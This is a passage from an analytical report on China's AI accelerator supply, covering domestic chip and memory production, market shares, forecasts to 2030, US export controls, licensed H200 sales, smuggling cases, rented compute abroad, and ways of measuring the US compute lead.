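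Matching the American site's 16-bit performance would take 64 such halls. They would be useful for running models, since separate halls can serve separate users, but much less useful for training one large model, because Huawei's fast links reach only a little over 200 meters. A training site can be far from users, as remote western sites are, but it needs hundreds of megawatts in one place. A total of spare power across several provinces doesn't show that any one site has that much.

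Better chips would also do more work in the same hall. At the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts each, 8 megawatts would power about 5,300 H200s, which would do more than twice as much 8-bit work as the 5,120 Ascends.

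## How many AI chips China can make

China cannot make enough accelerators to fill its data centers, according to Huawei. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report on remarks by Eric Xu, says the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even at home and plans no large-scale exports. The size of the shortage is harder to establish, since estimates of Chinese output in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1.7 million chips. The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things.

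### From wafer to accelerator

A factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A packaging company joins the working dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 910C has two processor dies, so a million working dies make at most 500,000 of these chips, and fewer if memory runs short. Each step has its own bottleneck, which a different export control makes worse.

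| Step | Weak point in China | Control that holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Printing dies at home | Slow production and many faulty dies | Bans on EUV scanners, partial limits on older lithography machines and other tools |
| Ordering dies abroad | A stock of TSMC dies that will run out | License rules for foreign factories that use American technology |
| High-bandwidth memory | No Chinese production in volume | The December 2024 ban on HBM sales, and the lack of EUV scanners |
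| Advanced packaging | Limited capacity | License rules for foreign packaging companies |

SMIC's substitute for EUV is multipatterning on immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. If a layer needs three exposures, a machine finishes a third as many wafers in the same time. Every extra exposure is also another chance of a defect. A standard approximation for the yield, the share of dies that work, is:

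yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. If a wafer has room for 90 dies of 6 square centimeters each and has 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 55 percent of the dies work, which is enough for about 25 two-die accelerators. Doubling the defect rate cuts the yield to 30 percent, which is enough for only 13 or 14 accelerators. These defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

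SMIC's newest process, N+3, belongs roughly to the 5-nanometer class. It fits more transistors into the same area, but without EUV it also needs more repeated exposures, so SMIC may get better chips but fewer working ones. Many companies want SMIC's capacity. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited output a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips.

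SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit that picture only loosely. Revenue rose 34 percent from a year earlier to a record $3.19 billion, and the company used 97.3 percent of its capacity, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But consumer electronics accounted for two fifths of that revenue. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the AI-related products co-chief executive Zhao Haijun singled out were power, specialty memory and controller chips rather than accelerators. Zhao expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that could last until the middle or end of 2028.

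Huawei has relied on TSMC as well as SMIC. TSMC made nearly three million dies for it, enough for almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs. McGuire suspects that most, and possibly all, 910-series chips contain TSMC dies. If so, Huawei's sales so far are a poor guide to how many chips SMIC can make, and the gap will become clear once the TSMC dies run out.

Washington has since made it harder to build up another such stock. US rules presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer lacks approved or authorized status, and a November 2026 BIS rule leaves foreign factories and packaging companies fewer ways to prove otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the license requirement applies worldwide and designers based outside Taiwan and certain groups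 of countries cannot obtain authorized status.

### The memory problem

Memory is the weakest part of China's AI chip supply chain, because no Chinese company produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. That includes ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, even though it is making large profits and plans to expand. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of the year, after a loss a year earlier. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000.

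CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's H200, to several Chinese chip designers, and planned limited production by the end of 2026. Only about 20 to 30 percent of its HBM output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like the previous generation. Raising the yield from 25 to 70 percent would give CXMT 2.8 times as much working HBM from the same wafers. But CXMT may not be in a hurry to expand HBM production. Its gross margin was almost 85 percent in the first half of 2026, mostly from ordinary DRAM, so each wafer it moves to low-yielding HBM probably costs it money.

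The company is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due at the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a finished stack, the plant could supply only 5,000 accelerators a month at six stacks each, as in an H200. If a unit is a wafer, the capacity is far larger. Another Chinese company, XMC, began building an HBM line in early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production there.

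Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. In March 2026 it launched a card with the Ascend 950PR chip and 112 gigabytes of this memory. The supplier could be Chinese, or Huawei could be using up foreign memory that it bought before the December 2024 ban. The answer matters a good deal for 2027, because Huawei will eventually run out if it depends on a stockpile rather than a supplier that can make more.

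Huawei's plans depend on someone solving the problem. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, would have 288 gigabytes of memory delivering 14.4 terabytes a second, 3.6 times as fast as the 950DT's but still slower than the memory in Nvidia's 2026 Rubin. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, has promoted a technique called LogicFolding as a way to improve processors without EUV. The company hopes it will bring transistor density close to that of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. So far it has appeared in a phone processor. If the technique raises density by stacking layers of circuits, each chip would use more silicon, so it would not ease China's wafer shortage.

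### Why the estimates for 2025 and 2026 differ

| Source of the estimate | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | AI chips made in China | 200,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | Huawei's AI chips | 300,000–400,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Dies Huawei could produce | up to 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | Chips Huawei could finish | 200,000–300,000 |
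| IDC | 2025 | Accelerators shipped by all Chinese suppliers | about 1.65 million |
| Press reports of Huawei's plan | 2026 | Ascend 910C only | 600,000 |
| McGuire, median and high cases | 2026 | Huawei's AI chips | 1 million and 2 million |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Accelerators shipped by Huawei | 572,000 |

The 1.5 million dies in SemiAnalysis's estimate would be enough for 750,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. But SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 300,000 chips at most. Treating the die count as a chip count would therefore overstate Huawei's expected output at least fivefold.

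The official American figure is harder to reconcile with the market data. Huawei shipped a little over 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is about 50% more than the Commerce Department expected from all of China in the whole year. Both figures could be right, because IDC counts shipments regardless of when or where the dies were made, and its total may include simpler accelerators that only run finished models. Those chips can use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so the HBM shortage does not limit them. The Commerce Department was also defending the controls, which gave it a reason to prefer a low number.

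The reported plan for 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 does not conflict with Huawei's shipments of 572,000 chips in six months, because Huawei was also selling the 950 series and other models.

Huang's figure of "millions" for Huawei's shipments is too high for a single year. World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* reports that IDC's 2025 total for all Chinese suppliers was below two million. Huang's figure could be right if he was adding up several years or counting dies. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites TrendForce's forecast that China would ship five million high-end AI chips in 2026. That also looks too high for domestic chips alone, because IDC counted only about two million accelerators in the first half of the year, including imports.

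Unit counts also don't show differences in performance. If each of Huawei's 572,000 accelerators were as fast as a 910C, they would do as much 16-bit work as about 112,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough for fewer than three 100-megawatt American sites. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American companies would make at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. McGuire's median case gives a similar result for Huawei and Nvidia alone, with Huawei's output below 3 percent of Nvidia's and falling toward 1 percent in 2027.

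Those estimates date from late 2025, and Huawei has since done about as well as McGuire's median case. If it ships as many accelerators in the second half of 2026 as in the first, it will reach 1.14 million, compared with one million in that case. Even his high case of two million gave Huawei only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Higher Chinese output could change the ratio of 50 somewhat, but the two countries would still be far apart.

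### The Chinese market in 2026

Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, still more than Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's market share was 34 percent and Huawei's was 28 percent. Xu has said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia, though he admitted that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. The two statements may refer to different months.

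Behind Huawei, the market is fragmented. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, gets more attention than its roughly 100,000 chips would suggest. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) names it alongside Huawei as a leader of the domestic expansion, and the Swiss bank UBS thinks its scale, chip performance and ties to large cloud companies set it apart from other listed Chinese designers. Alibaba, unusually, can install its own chips in its own cloud and sell the computing. More than 650 outside customers had used Alibaba's chips by August 2026, and the next model should reach mass production in early 2027.

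Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI accelerator market rose from 41 percent in 2025 to about 64 percent in the first half of 2026. Total shipments stayed at the same pace, with about four million accelerators shipped in China in 2025 and about two million in the first half of 2026. Domestic chips were therefore replacing imports rather than adding to them, even though Chinese demand for AI computing was rising quickly. We would expect this pattern if China were short of chips. Market share is a misleading measure of progress, because a country that imported no chips would have a domestic share of 100 percent however few it made.

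### Three cases to 2030

In a November 2026 forecast, UBS expects domestic shipments to rise from 1.7 million accelerators in 2025 to 3.7 million in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028, which would still be 20 to 30 percent below demand, according to UDN's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*. It expects 10.4 million in 2030. UBS assumes that the shortages of factory capacity and HBM will be worst in 2026 and 2027, ease from 2028 and have largely ended by 2030, according to etnet's *瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元*.

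An increase in shipments from 1.7 million to 10.4 million in five years is growth of about 44 percent a year. UDN reports it as 72 percent, but that is the growth rate of revenue. The difference means that UBS expects the average price of a chip to rise by about 20 percent a year, presumably because the chips get better.

The low and high cases below are this report's own calculations. Both start from IDC's count for the first half of 2026, which is equivalent to about 2.6 million domestic accelerators a year, 55 percent more than in 2025.

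| Case | Assumption | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | HBM yields stay poor and output grows about half as fast as UBS expects, 20 percent a year | 2.6 million | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |
| Middle (UBS) | HBM and factory capacity both ease from 2028 | about 2.5 million | 5.5 million | 10.4 million |
| High | The growth of 2026, 55 percent a year, continues without a break | 2.6 million | 6.2 million | 14.8 million |

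Output could fall below the low case if 2026 shipments relied heavily on stockpiled TSMC dies and imported memory, because Chinese factories would have to replace those parts before total output could grow. In the middle case, China would make about as many accelerators in 2030 as McGuire assumed Nvidia would make in 2027, though China's would be less powerful.

Which shortage separates these cases? A rough count of wafers points to memory. Suppose all 10.4 million accelerators in the middle case have two large dies, as in the yield example above. SMIC and other factories would need 35,000 wafers a month at the better yield and 64,000 at the worse one. If each accelerator also uses six stacks of HBM with eight memory dies per stack, and a wafer holds 500 such dies, the memory needs are:

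10.4 million × 6 × 8 / 500 ≈ 1 million wafers a year at perfect yield

At a yield of 25 percent, that becomes about 330,000 wafers a month, more than the present capacity of all three CXMT factories. At SK Hynix's yield of 70 percent, it is about 120,000, a fifth of CXMT's planned capacity. The calculation assumes that the reported yields are the share of memory dies that end up in working stacks, and it overstates the need to the extent that some accelerators don't use HBM. Even so, it suggests that HBM yield determines whether China reaches the middle case or only the low one. For the high case, China would also need many more 7-nanometer or 5-nanometer wafers, and lithography would matter more.

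Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that usually stresses the industry's successes, also lists HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as constraints on output.

### Do chip controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls think Washington created the competitor it now worries about. In May 2025 Huang said that export controls had given talented Chinese companies extra drive and government support, according to JawaPos' *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026). Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* argues, much as ITIF does, that restrictions give Chinese chipmakers customers and revenue, and adds that the profits pay for research. SMIC's research spending did rise 27 percent in a year, to $258 million in the third quarter of 2026.

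The timing offers some support. ServerNews reports that the American restriction on the weak H20 in 2025 alarmed Beijing, which began steering companies toward domestic accelerators. That campaign was already under way when Washington allowed the H200. Xu, speaking from the seller's side, also says that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but that no foreign government can cut off their supply.

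*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for a response in software by measuring how often developers copied public code repositories for language models to work on them. Around major American policy events, the weekly number of copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls. The policies may not have caused it, because Chinese AI was also growing fast in those years for other reasons. The study also concerns open models, which may help China do without American technology but do not produce chips.

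Phillips-Robins, however, argues that China's drive for a domestic supply chain long predates American restrictions on AI chips. Jin and colleagues also note that Chinese five-year plans adopted before October 2022 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. Beijing has continued to favor domestic chips even when American ones were on offer. After Trump's H200 announcement, Chinese officials considered making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs, and the H200s held in Hong Kong were still waiting for Beijing's approval in November 2026. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to both the American and Chinese governments, but the market data can't show how much each contributed.

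Chinese buyers are less committed to self-sufficiency than their government is. Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit* describes Chinese projects worth more than $3 billion, including buildings and power systems, that developers designed around restricted Nvidia chips. Local governments and universities back some of these projects, even though public institutions would be the most likely to prefer domestic hardware if the controls had persuaded users to do so.

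The argument that controls help Huawei is also weaker while Chinese factories are full. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends more customers to Huawei, but Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so in the short run the extra demand raises prices and profits, not output. For the same reason, selling H200s to China would take few sales from Huawei for now and do little to hold it back. Both effects will get stronger once the profits have paid for new factories, or once supply catches up with demand, which UBS forecasts for around 2030.

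The controls on chips have therefore probably sped up the switch to domestic accelerators among companies that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. But they can't have done much so far to increase the number China makes, because production depends on machines and memory that China can't get with money alone. Phillips-Robins concludes that if Washington wants Nvidia to take customers from Chinese chipmakers, it should also restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, starting by banning all sales to China of the immersion machines that SMIC uses in place of EUV. The current ban covers only some Chinese companies. ASML makes these machines, so the decision also rests with the Dutch government, which Phillips-Robins expects to be skeptical of new restrictions from an administration that is itself letting China buy better chips.

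## Licensed sales, smuggling and rented computing abroad

Chinese companies also get computing power from foreign chips, which they buy from Nvidia under American license, get from smugglers, or rent in data centers abroad. By late 2026 renting was probably the largest of these sources. Beijing kept most of the licensed chips out of mainland China.

### Beijing's block on the H200

By May 2026 BIS had licensed about 880,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* lists some of the approvals: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. This makes it harder to check the exporter's promise to keep the chips from military users, although it does not make the four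 companies military users under the rule.

Even with an American license, every purchase must pass a review by China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Nvidia briefly paused H200 production in March because it was waiting for Beijing's approval. In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that very few of the chips had shipped. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reports that the first shipments brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data center revenue for the quarter ending July 26. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying, that is fewer than 33,000 chips.

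ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. If "several" means three to six, 30,000 to 60,000 chips had reached the mainland by this route, at most 7 percent of the number BIS approved. Small additional quantities came through intermediaries.

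In August Nvidia forecast no data center computing revenue from China for the following quarter. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, about 2 percent of its total revenue. The figure covers the whole Hopper generation, so H200 sales may have been lower. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. The Vanguard USA quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, as saying China had largely refused delivery before then.

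About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by then. Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to at most $3.3 billion, enough for roughly 120,000 chips at $27,000 each. So most of the chips in Hong Kong seem to be unsold, unless Nvidia records sales of them differently.

Beijing says it wants to depend less on American technology, and its reported plan for the H200 reflects that. In July, according to The Information, a technology publication, officials told companies they could buy fewer than 200,000 of the chips in all, for training models. The officials wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors where possible. This division suits Huawei's chips, which are better at running models than at training very large ones.

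Chinese companies have also turned to weaker Nvidia products that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a list price of about $11,700 each, or more than $35 billion in total. Such products probably account for most of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026, because very few licensed H200s had arrived by then. But this supply was also running short by November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

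### Chips in Hong Kong without power

Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. According to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Financial Times report, Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its allowance off the mainland. The article says Beijing directed buyers to Hong Kong, which cannot power the chips.

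US rules leave few other places for these chips, because the January policy does not cover data centers that Chinese companies run in other countries. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a chip there can meet both Washington's condition and Beijing's.

Suppose a company has licenses for 100,000 H200s and may bring only 10,000 to the mainland. At the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the other 90,000 need 135 megawatts (MW) in Hong Kong. If the company can find only 30 MW, 20,000 can run and 70,000 stay idle. The company is power-bound, although the mainland has plenty of electricity a short distance away.

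All 600,000 chips would need about 900 MW. On the mainland, that would be less than 1 percent of the effective generating capacity China added in 2024. A buyer short of power would normally try to replace H200s with chips that do more work per watt, such as Blackwells, but Washington does not allow those in Hong Kong either.

Reuters describes the stockpile as chips awaiting shipment to the mainland, while the other report says they were meant for Hong Kong data centers. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese agencies did not answer Reuters' questions. Under either account, the chips were adding almost nothing to China's computing power.

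### What black-market prices show

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,500 per chip, including its share of the server's price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a procurement result showing that a university bought or planned to buy two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each. That is much less per chip than the server sellers were asking, but still more than twice the licensed price.

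These prices are for the chips alone, without electricity, so they point to a shortage of chips rather than of power. Large American customers could reportedly get H200s for less than $20,000 each in late 2025. For a Chinese buyer, the electricity to run an H200 for four years would cost about $2,900 at the subsidized rate, or about $7,400 at the price that large cloud companies seem to pay. That is 3 to 7 percent of the chip's black-market price, so a buyer willing to pay that price has far more trouble finding chips than paying for power.

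The H200 price reflects Beijing's import restrictions as well as American controls. If Beijing let in the chips stored in Hong Kong, the price would probably fall without any change in US policy. Blackwell prices are a better guide to the American restrictions, because Washington has never licensed those chips for China. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a Blackwell server, and Downing gives $2.8 million for a system with B300s. These prices also include a premium for legal risk, and high asking prices don't show how many chips are sold.

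### How many chips smugglers bring in

Smuggled chips usually begin as legal sales. A server maker puts Nvidia's chips into a machine and sells it to a company in a country without restrictions. The machine then passes through several more owners before it reaches China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). A year earlier he had said Nvidia had found no such cases, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told the committee in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

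The best-documented recent case involves a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg found restricted hardware listed in documents that companies there had filed to get loans (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, The Straits Times). One company pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral. The rack has about as much total processing power (TPP) as 255 H200s. A second company described a server with Blackwell chips and said it had 32 servers with H200s, which would be 256 H200s at eight per server.

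Customs records show one possible route, an $11 million air shipment that the second company received from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as storage chassis but gave the product code for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 was too high for storage equipment but normal for servers with Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 servers, or about 330 chips. These may include the 32 H200 servers in the loan documents, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

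Local media say the site is designed for 800,000 servers. If each held eight H200s, the site would need 9.6 gigawatts (GW), almost a third of Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips worldwide, so the 800,000 must include many ordinary servers or be a distant goal. Bloomberg also found that the planned ratio of computing power to electricity would be extremely hard to reach with Chinese chips, which suggests that the developers expected to get foreign ones.

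These documents cover hundreds of chips. American officials believe the whole trade is worth billions of dollars, which gives a very wide range for the number. The calculation below treats "billions" as $2 billion to $9 billion. It takes the late-2026 black-market price for the low estimate and the price on the 2025 customs record, about $33,000 per chip, for the high one:

low: $2 billion / $112,500 ≈ 18,000 chips

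high: $9 billion / $33,000 ≈ 270,000 chips

The officials' figure comes without dates, so it may cover one year or several. If buyers spent much of the money on Blackwells, they would have received fewer but more powerful chips. Smugglers also need time to hide what they do. A large training cluster requires thousands of matching chips together, and a buyer cannot count on smugglers to deliver them that way.

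### Did Nvidia's newest chips reach China?

The argument over the Shanghai chips became a political dispute because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and was once Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its founder, Alice Huang, has ties to companies that invested in the Shanghai project.

The day after the resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized the Commerce Department. In The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he said his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He also said Trump had made clear that China should receive no Nvidia chip above the H100, although Trump had approved sales of the more powerful H200. The government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist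 in November. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company blocked some inspections of its shipments.

A week after his criticism, Bessent said that the proper restrictions were now in place. On November 22 he was still waiting for Nvidia's answers about chips in China, according to Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026). Bloomberg's report on the Blackwell rack came out five days later. On November 29 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told CNN that export policy "has to be tightened up" if the newest chips had reached China, but did not say that they had. He also said the chips would soon be outdated, which is little reassurance because Nvidia's much older Ampere chips are still in demand.

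By early December there was strong evidence that some Blackwells had reached China. Bloomberg matched the rack's serial number to a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, in a public warranty database. A borrower overstating its collateral could not easily have invented a serial number that matched the right model. Nobody has established publicly how the rack got to Shanghai or how many others followed it. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware there, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

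### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data center by renting them and sending its data over the internet, without owning the chips or bringing them to China. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

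Renting computing abroad was largely legal for Chinese companies for years. American rules restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies even outside China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. A company challenging the new restrictions could cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

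BIS changed its position with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) described it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual description for the agency's own rule and another sign of the quarrel with Commerce. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the limit works out at:

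1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H200

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With B300s, the limit is about 214 chips, or three racks. Data centers that share workloads count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company might still be able to rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. That could work for serving a model to users but not for training a large one.

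The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying American companies. It covers foreign companies that train models on behalf of Chinese ones. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. Chips used for recommender systems can also train language models, so BIS couldn't enforce the limits of this exemption without knowing what a customer was running.

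Existing rentals could continue for a time. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

In early November, Nvidia reportedly began to restrict the business itself by telling cloud partners to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* (Udinmwen, 2026). Suppose a provider earns $80 million from Chinese customers and $20 million from others. It could comply by cutting its Chinese business to about $19 million, or it could keep all its Chinese customers and raise its other revenue to about $83 million. The BIS limit is stricter for large providers because it does not rise as they grow.

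GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026) reports that Nvidia also told manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia. Nvidia does not appear to have confirmed this. If the report is true, the halt would limit the supply of new chips for rent even before BIS began to refuse licenses.

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The best clue is Jefferies' forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. Assuming revenue of $50,000 per Blackwell-class chip, including networking, that is 880,000 to 1.24 million chips. This probably overstates the number rented by Chinese companies, since the license requirements for five countries would also apply to some chips for other customers.

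At 2 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 1.8 to 2.5 GW of electricity in the countries that host them. A Chinese company that rents computing abroad can't use China's cheap power there, and it competes for data center space and grid connections much as an American company does. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

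### How much foreign chips add

Huawei is on course to ship 1.14 million accelerators in 2026. If all of them are as fast as an Ascend 910C, they will provide about 890,000 petaflops of 16-bit computing. Under Jefferies' range, the rented chips would provide 2.2 million to 3.1 million petaflops, or 2.5 to 3.5 times as much. Even if only half of the lower figure went to Chinese customers, they would gain more computing power from a year's new rentals than from a year of Huawei's production.

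China's chip shortage was therefore much less severe in 2026 than its domestic output suggests, although black-market prices show that it was still acute. It could get worse in 2027 if BIS enforces the rental rule strictly, or ease somewhat if Beijing lets in the chips that are in Hong Kong. The percentages in the table compare 16-bit performance with Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

| Channel | Volume | Quality | Reliability for Chinese buyers |
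|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | 30,000–60,000 chips (3–7 percent) | Good for training, a generation or more behind Nvidia's best | Poor: both governments must approve, and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Licensed H200s held in Hong Kong | About 600,000 chips (about 66 percent if they ran) | The same | Almost none until Beijing admits them or Hong Kong finds power |
| Graphics cards below the US limits | More than 3 million ordered, deliveries unknown | Well below the H200 | Moderate: legal, but in short supply |
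| Smuggled chips | Roughly 18,000–270,000 over an unknown period (2–30 percent) | Mostly Hopper, some Blackwell | Poor: expensive, irregular and hard to gather in one place |
| Chips rented abroad | Perhaps 0.9–1.2 million new chips a year, probably an overestimate (250–350 percent) | The best, including Blackwell | Good until November 2026, doubtful after February 2027 |

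## Does the American lead widen or narrow?

At the end of 2025, America had roughly five times as much AI compute as Chinese companies could use. The ratio will probably rise through 2030, even if electricity limits American growth for the rest of the decade. It is most likely to fall if China buys large numbers of up-to-date American chips.

### Ratio, gap and delay

If America has compute A and China has compute C, the three measures of the compute lead are:

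ratio = A / C

gap = A − C

delay = the time since America had as much compute as China has now

Suppose American compute doubles every year and has just gone from 100 units to 200, while China's has gone from 20 to 50.

| Measure | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 5 | 4 |
| Gap | 80 units | 150 units |
| Delay | 2.3 years | 2 years |

China grew faster, so the US-to-China ratio fell and China's delay shortened, but the absolute gap almost doubled. Critics and defenders of the controls could therefore both cite accurate figures, the ratio for critics and the gap for defenders.

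When American growth is steady, the delay follows from the ratio:

delay = log(ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

A fivefold American lead in compute puts China 2.3 years behind if American compute has doubled every year, but 4 years behind if it has grown only 1.5-fold a year. At a given ratio, slower American growth means a longer delay, because America passed China's present level longer ago. How long China will take to reach today's American level depends on how fast China's compute grows.

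### The starting shares

ITIF puts America's share of the world's computing capacity at 44 percent and China's at about a quarter, a ratio of less than two to one. But most counts of AI chips put about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in America. ITIF's figures cover data centers in general, including those that handle email, video and online shopping, and a country can have many data centers but few AI chips.

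Suppose, for illustration, that America has 44 gigawatts (GW) of data centers, a third of it for AI, and China has 25 GW, a fifth of it for AI. If Chinese AI chips do 40 percent as much work per watt, the ratio in AI compute is:

(44 × 1/3) / (25 × 1/5 × 0.4) ≈ 7

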